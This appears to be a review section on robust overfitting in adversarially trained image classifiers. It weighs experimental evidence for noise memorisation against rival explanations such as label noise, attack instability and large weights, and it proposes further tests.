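Noise memorisation is a plausible cause of part of the robust overfitting in image classifiers, but the evidence is indirect. Photographs have no labelled noise patches, so researchers cannot measure a network's noise response directly. They vary the training images, labels or network and check whether robust test accuracy changes as the theory predicts.

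The theorems do not cover these networks. For the CIFAR-10 training set, Lee and Chung's condition on dimension would require patches of at least 2.5 billion values, while a whole image has only 3,072. The experiments can therefore only test whether a similar mechanism operates in them.

### Can a network memorise images under attack?

A real training attack changes the whole image, not only the signal patch. To test whether networks can still memorise under such an attack, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, meaning the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. All the CIFAR-10 experiments below use this budget unless another is given.

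Standard adversarial training did not converge, even when Dong and colleagues changed the architecture, the optimiser, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. But TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images. With the true labels, both methods reach nearly 100%.

TRADES fits the unperturbed images and adds a penalty when the predictions for perturbed and unperturbed versions differ. The network began to memorise the unperturbed images in the first 25 epochs, and the perturbed ones only later. Standard adversarial training lacks this easier first stage, and its gradients change direction sharply from one epoch to the next. When Dong and colleagues modified it to begin with the loss on unperturbed images and gradually shift the weight to perturbed ones, the network also memorised the random labels. An attack on the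 whole image therefore makes memorisation harder but does not rule it out.

Memorisation under attack also takes a large network. In their 2025 paper, Li and Li trained a 34-layer network, WideResNet-34, at four widths.

| Width factor | Robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% |
| 2 | 79.82% |
| 5 | 97.37% |
| 10 | 99.57% |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the three smallest of five networks predicted the same class for every image under adversarial training, although they could learn the digits without an adversary. The two largest fitted more than 99% of the perturbed training images.

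These accuracies do not distinguish between memorised noise and useful features, since a wider network has room for more of both. Li and Li also found that the gap between robust training and test accuracy gradually shrank at the largest sizes, which should not have happened if the extra width had served only to memorise noise.

### Training images that networks fail to fit

Lee and Chung looked in CIFAR-10 for the unlearnable samples described in their theory. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each network at the epoch when its robust test accuracy was highest, before overfitting set in. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within the budget. They call an image unlearnable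 if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

| Architecture, from small to large | Unlearnable images | Share of training set | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18% | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3% | 16,397 |

The two counts for WideResNet-34-10 are the same as those Lee and Chung give for CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error. The trend does not depend on the WideResNet-34-10 counts, because WideResNet-28-10 has almost as few unlearnable images.

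Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent the robust features of some images. As further evidence, they reconstructed images from the activations in ResNet-18's second-to-last layer. The reconstructions of learnable images had recognisable shapes, while those of unlearnable images were distorted or resembled noise. This suggests that the network extracts little of use from the unlearnable images, but not that it has memorised their noise.

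The counts are weaker evidence about what a network can represent. They refer to training images, and a large network may have memorised some of these images by its best epoch, so those images would no longer count as unlearnable. The counts also depend on the training method. The ten WideResNet-34-10 networks from standard adversarial training all misclassified the same 2,608 images, but ten networks of the same architecture that learned from an uncertain teacher had 9,682 misclassified images in common.

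The number of unlearnable images also grows with the attack budget. For ResNet-18 it is 38 at a budget of 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. In the theorem, the network cannot detect the signal of an unlearnable sample at any budget. Unless ResNet-18 had already memorised the images, it can evidently use some feature of nearly every one when the attack is weak, and a stronger attack removes that feature. This mechanism is closer to the one in Li and Li's 2025 theorem, where the perturbation erases almost all of the signal.

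### What happens when a network fits these images

If unlearnable images cause robust overfitting, adding more of them should make it worse. Lee and Chung built training sets for ResNet-18 from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy under standard adversarial training fell further, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew. The loss of learnable images cannot be the main reason for this, because networks that learned from an uncertain teacher kept a stable robust test accuracy even at 20%.

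A share of 20% is far more than the small multiple of log d in the theorem. For d = 3,072, log d is about 8, while 20% of 20,000 images is 4,000. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such images do harm, but not the more surprising claim that a few are enough.

Lee and Chung also tested what the network learns from the unlearnable images by shuffling the labels of all 5,217 and leaving the other labels correct. ResNet-18 still fitted the shuffled labels of almost all these images under attack, and its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images, robust test accuracy was much lower.

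This is the strongest evidence for memorisation in real images, because the correct labels of the unlearnable images evidently did not improve robustness on new ones. Dong and colleagues could not get standard adversarial training to fit random labels, but every label in their experiment was random, whereas here most of the training set still had correct labels that the network could learn from. The result does not prove that the network used noise, because it might have used genuine features that are too rare to matter for the test set.

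Lee and Chung also followed individual test images from the best epoch to the last.

| Test images under attack | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Right at both epochs | 34.36% | 40.24% |
| Right only at the best epoch | 10.21% | 7.32% |
| Right only at the last epoch | 3.30% | 3.72% |
| Wrong at both epochs | 52.13% | 48.72% |

Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of the images in the second row correctly. The patch model predicts this loss of robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

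The table also shows that late memorisation can explain only part of the robust error. Under standard adversarial training, robust test accuracy falls from 44.6% at the best epoch to 37.7%, a loss of about 7 points. But at the best epoch the network already misclassifies 55% of the test images under attack, and noise memorised later cannot have caused those errors. In Lee and Chung's model, a network that learns the signal without memorising noise is almost perfectly robust, so either real networks memorise a lot of noise early on or most of their errors have another cause.

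### Confident and uncertain teachers

In adversarial distillation, a student network is trained on perturbed images to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher, rather than the labels. Lee and Chung's theory predicts that a teacher that is confident about unlearnable images forces the student to memorise their noise. An uncertain teacher does not, because a student that finds no usable signal in an image can match an uncertain target without fitting the noise. They measure the teacher's uncertainty by its entropy,

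H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the teacher gives to class c. They average H over the unlearnable images, which they perturb to fool the student. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for a uniform guess.

The table lists four teachers and the robust test accuracy of their ResNet-18 students at two budgets. The teachers' accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, at 8/255.

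| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student at 2/255 | Student at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 80.18% | 55.47% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 81.42% | 53.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 79.89% | 44.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 79.46% | 41.85% |

At 8/255, the students' accuracy tracks the teachers' entropy rather than the teachers' robustness. The second and fourth teachers are about equally robust, yet their students differ by almost 12 points in accuracy. At 2/255, where ResNet-18 has only 38 unlearnable images, all four students are within 2 points of each other. The theory predicts this if a confident teacher does harm only through unlearnable images.

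Lee and Chung then compared one low-entropy teacher (0.059) with one high-entropy teacher (1.882) across five distillation methods.

| Average over five methods | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Accuracy against AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |

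Even the least robust student of the high-entropy teacher scored higher against AutoAttack (48.66%) than the most robust student of the low-entropy teacher (43.91%). The choice of teacher therefore mattered more than the choice of distillation method.

The two teachers differ in more than entropy, though. The low-entropy teacher is a much deeper network with a robust accuracy of 66.10%, compared with 57.71% for the other, and they were trained with different methods. The high-entropy teacher may also be less certain about ordinary images, which would give its students softer targets throughout. About half of the difference between the students was already present at their peaks, so the teacher affects more than late overfitting.

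Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids most of these differences. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 and used its checkpoints from the best and last epochs as teachers for new ResNet-18 students. The earlier checkpoint suppressed robust overfitting, while the later one made it worse. Because teacher and student had the same architecture, the later teacher cannot have used features that its student was unable to represent. Confident targets therefore seem harmful even when the teacher's confidence comes from its own overfitting.

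Lee and Chung recommend choosing the teacher with the highest entropy on the unlearnable images, which can be approximately identified with a single adversarially trained network. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 models, this entropy correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy predicted it poorly. The rule is useful whether or not noise memorisation is the reason it works.

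### How robust are the robust features?

Li and Li's 2024 theorem predicts that adversarial training teaches a network robust features and makes it almost perfectly robust. To test this on real images, they built modified images that produce the same internal activations as the originals in a reference network. Images built using an ordinarily trained reference network had mainly non-robust features, while those built using an adversarially trained one had mainly robust features. They then tested how well newly trained networks classified each kind.

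| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed test images | 95.74% | 86.28% |
| Perturbed test images | 0.00% | 45.13% |
| Non-robust features only | 91.79% | 10.88% |
| Robust features only | 61.26% | 67.88% |

Adversarial training changes the features in the predicted direction, mostly by suppressing the non-robust ones. But robust test accuracy is only 45.13%, well below the 67.88% for robust features alone. Memorised noise could explain some of this shortfall.

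Another part comes from the robust features themselves. Li and Li perturbed images so that their robust features resembled those of another class. An adversarially trained network then classified dogs as cats in 26% of attempts, but cars as planes in fewer than 3%. For similar classes, a perturbation budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change a feature that the theorem treats as safe. The theorem describes MNIST better, where robust test accuracy was 94.43%.

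### Are the labels wrong for perturbed images?

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to label noise. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a perturbation can make them so ambiguous that full confidence in the original label is no longer appropriate. The label is then effectively noisy, and the network has to memorise the image to fit it. In support, they found no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets, and two independently trained networks largely agreed on which training images were hardest under attack (rank correlation 0.85).

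Dong and colleagues' remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it, so its predictions for hard images can remain uncertain. They compared it with label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 against AutoAttack.

| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch | Fall |
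|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 points |
| With label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 points |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 points |

Softening all the labels equally helped only a little, but allowing uncertainty about particular images nearly eliminated the fall in robust accuracy. This makes it less likely that high-entropy teachers work simply because their targets are softer everywhere.

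The label explanation is largely compatible with noise memorisation. An unsuitable label would lead the network to memorise the image's noise, as a wrong label does in the patch model. The explanations differ on whether a perturbed image still shows its class clearly. According to Lee and Chung, it does, but the network is too limited to use this evidence.

Images that only small networks misclassify could decide between these explanations. If the counts are right, at least 7,420 of the images that every MobileNet-V2 network misclassified were classified correctly by at least one WideResNet-34-10. Researchers could train wide networks without these images, then test the networks on attacked versions of them. The images that the wide networks classified correctly would still show their class clearly. If those images caused robust overfitting in MobileNet-V2, unsuitable labels could not be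 the reason.

### Is the attack algorithm to blame?

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the way PGD computes perturbations. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result, and stable algorithms generalise well. Adversarial training can be unstable because a small change in the weights may change the perturbations a lot. Tian and Mao measure this by the largest value of

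‖J(x; w) − J(x; w′)‖ / ‖w − w′‖,

where J(x; w) is the perturbed version of image x for a network with weights w, and w and w′ are at least some minimum distance apart. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the step at that pixel reverses completely when the gradient crosses zero. If the ratio stays bounded however close the two sets of weights are, their bound on the generalisation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For PGD with the sign function, it approaches a constant instead.

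The experiments replaced the sign function in the attack with a smooth approximation. When the approximation was close, the test error rose after epoch 100, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but it did not rise when the approximation was much smoother. However, the networks trained with smoother attacks remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their training images. The smoother attack was therefore weaker, and the memorisation theory also predicts less overfitting under weak attacks. A fairer test would strengthen the smooth attack until it did as much damage as PGD. If overfitting then returned, the sign function would not be the cause.

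Lee and Chung's distillation results show that the sign function is not sufficient for robust overfitting, because replacing the teacher while keeping the same distillation method almost eliminated the late fall in accuracy. Tian and Mao themselves caution that an upper bound that can guarantee good generalisation may not explain poor generalisation.

### Do the perturbed images become harder to learn from?

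An earlier paper, *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023), examined the perturbed images themselves. At a series of checkpoints during adversarial training, they perturbed the training and test sets to fool the current network. For each checkpoint, they then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without further attack. On CIFAR-10, the new network's error on the perturbed test images rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% at the 120th, just as robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low.

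They conclude that the perturbed images become harder to generalise from. This seems to count against noise memorisation, because the new network starts without any memorised noise. But the attacked network had trained only on the training images. If it had memorised them, the attack might perturb the training and test images differently, and the new network would then be tested on a different kind of image from those it trained on.

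Researchers could check this by perturbing images that the attacked network had never seen and splitting them into a training set and a test set. If the error still rose, the perturbed images would be inherently harder to learn from. If it stayed low, memorisation in the attacked network would be the better explanation.

### Are large weights the cause?

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, relate poor robust generalisation to the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a family of models can match random signs on a given sample. For fully connected networks with l layers of width h, they prove that the complexity under attack is at most of order

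(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √N,

where B bounds the size of the inputs and M_j bounds the norm of the weights in layer j. This is the first such bound for networks with more than two layers. In their experiments, larger weight norms went together with a larger gap between robust training and test performance.

The perturbation budget contributes little to this bound. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, while the image typically has a length of about 30. If the bound explains why adversarial training generalises so much worse than ordinary training, the main reason must be that the weights are larger. Memorised noise would also make the weights larger, so the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

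Other measures of weight size have been poor predictors of generalisation. Dong and colleagues tested two, based on the spectral norm and the ℓ1 norm, on networks trained with true and random labels. Some networks trained on random labels had lower values than those trained on true labels, although they had learned nothing that generalises. To separate weight size from memorisation, researchers could train networks with and without the unlearnable images while keeping the weight norms equal. If only the networks trained on those images overfitted, large weights could not be the whole explanation.

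### How could memorisation be tested more directly?

Researchers could train many networks, each on all the learnable images and a different random half of the unlearnable ones. If only the networks trained on a particular unlearnable image withstand attacks on it, they have probably memorised it.

The patch model also implies that an effective perturbation of a new image should contain traces of the noise that the network memorised from particular training images. The perturbation should therefore fool other networks trained on the same unlearnable images more often than networks trained on the other half. Neither the stability bound nor the bound on weight norms predicts this difference. Finding it would link the memorised images to the failures on new ones, which existing experiments do not do.
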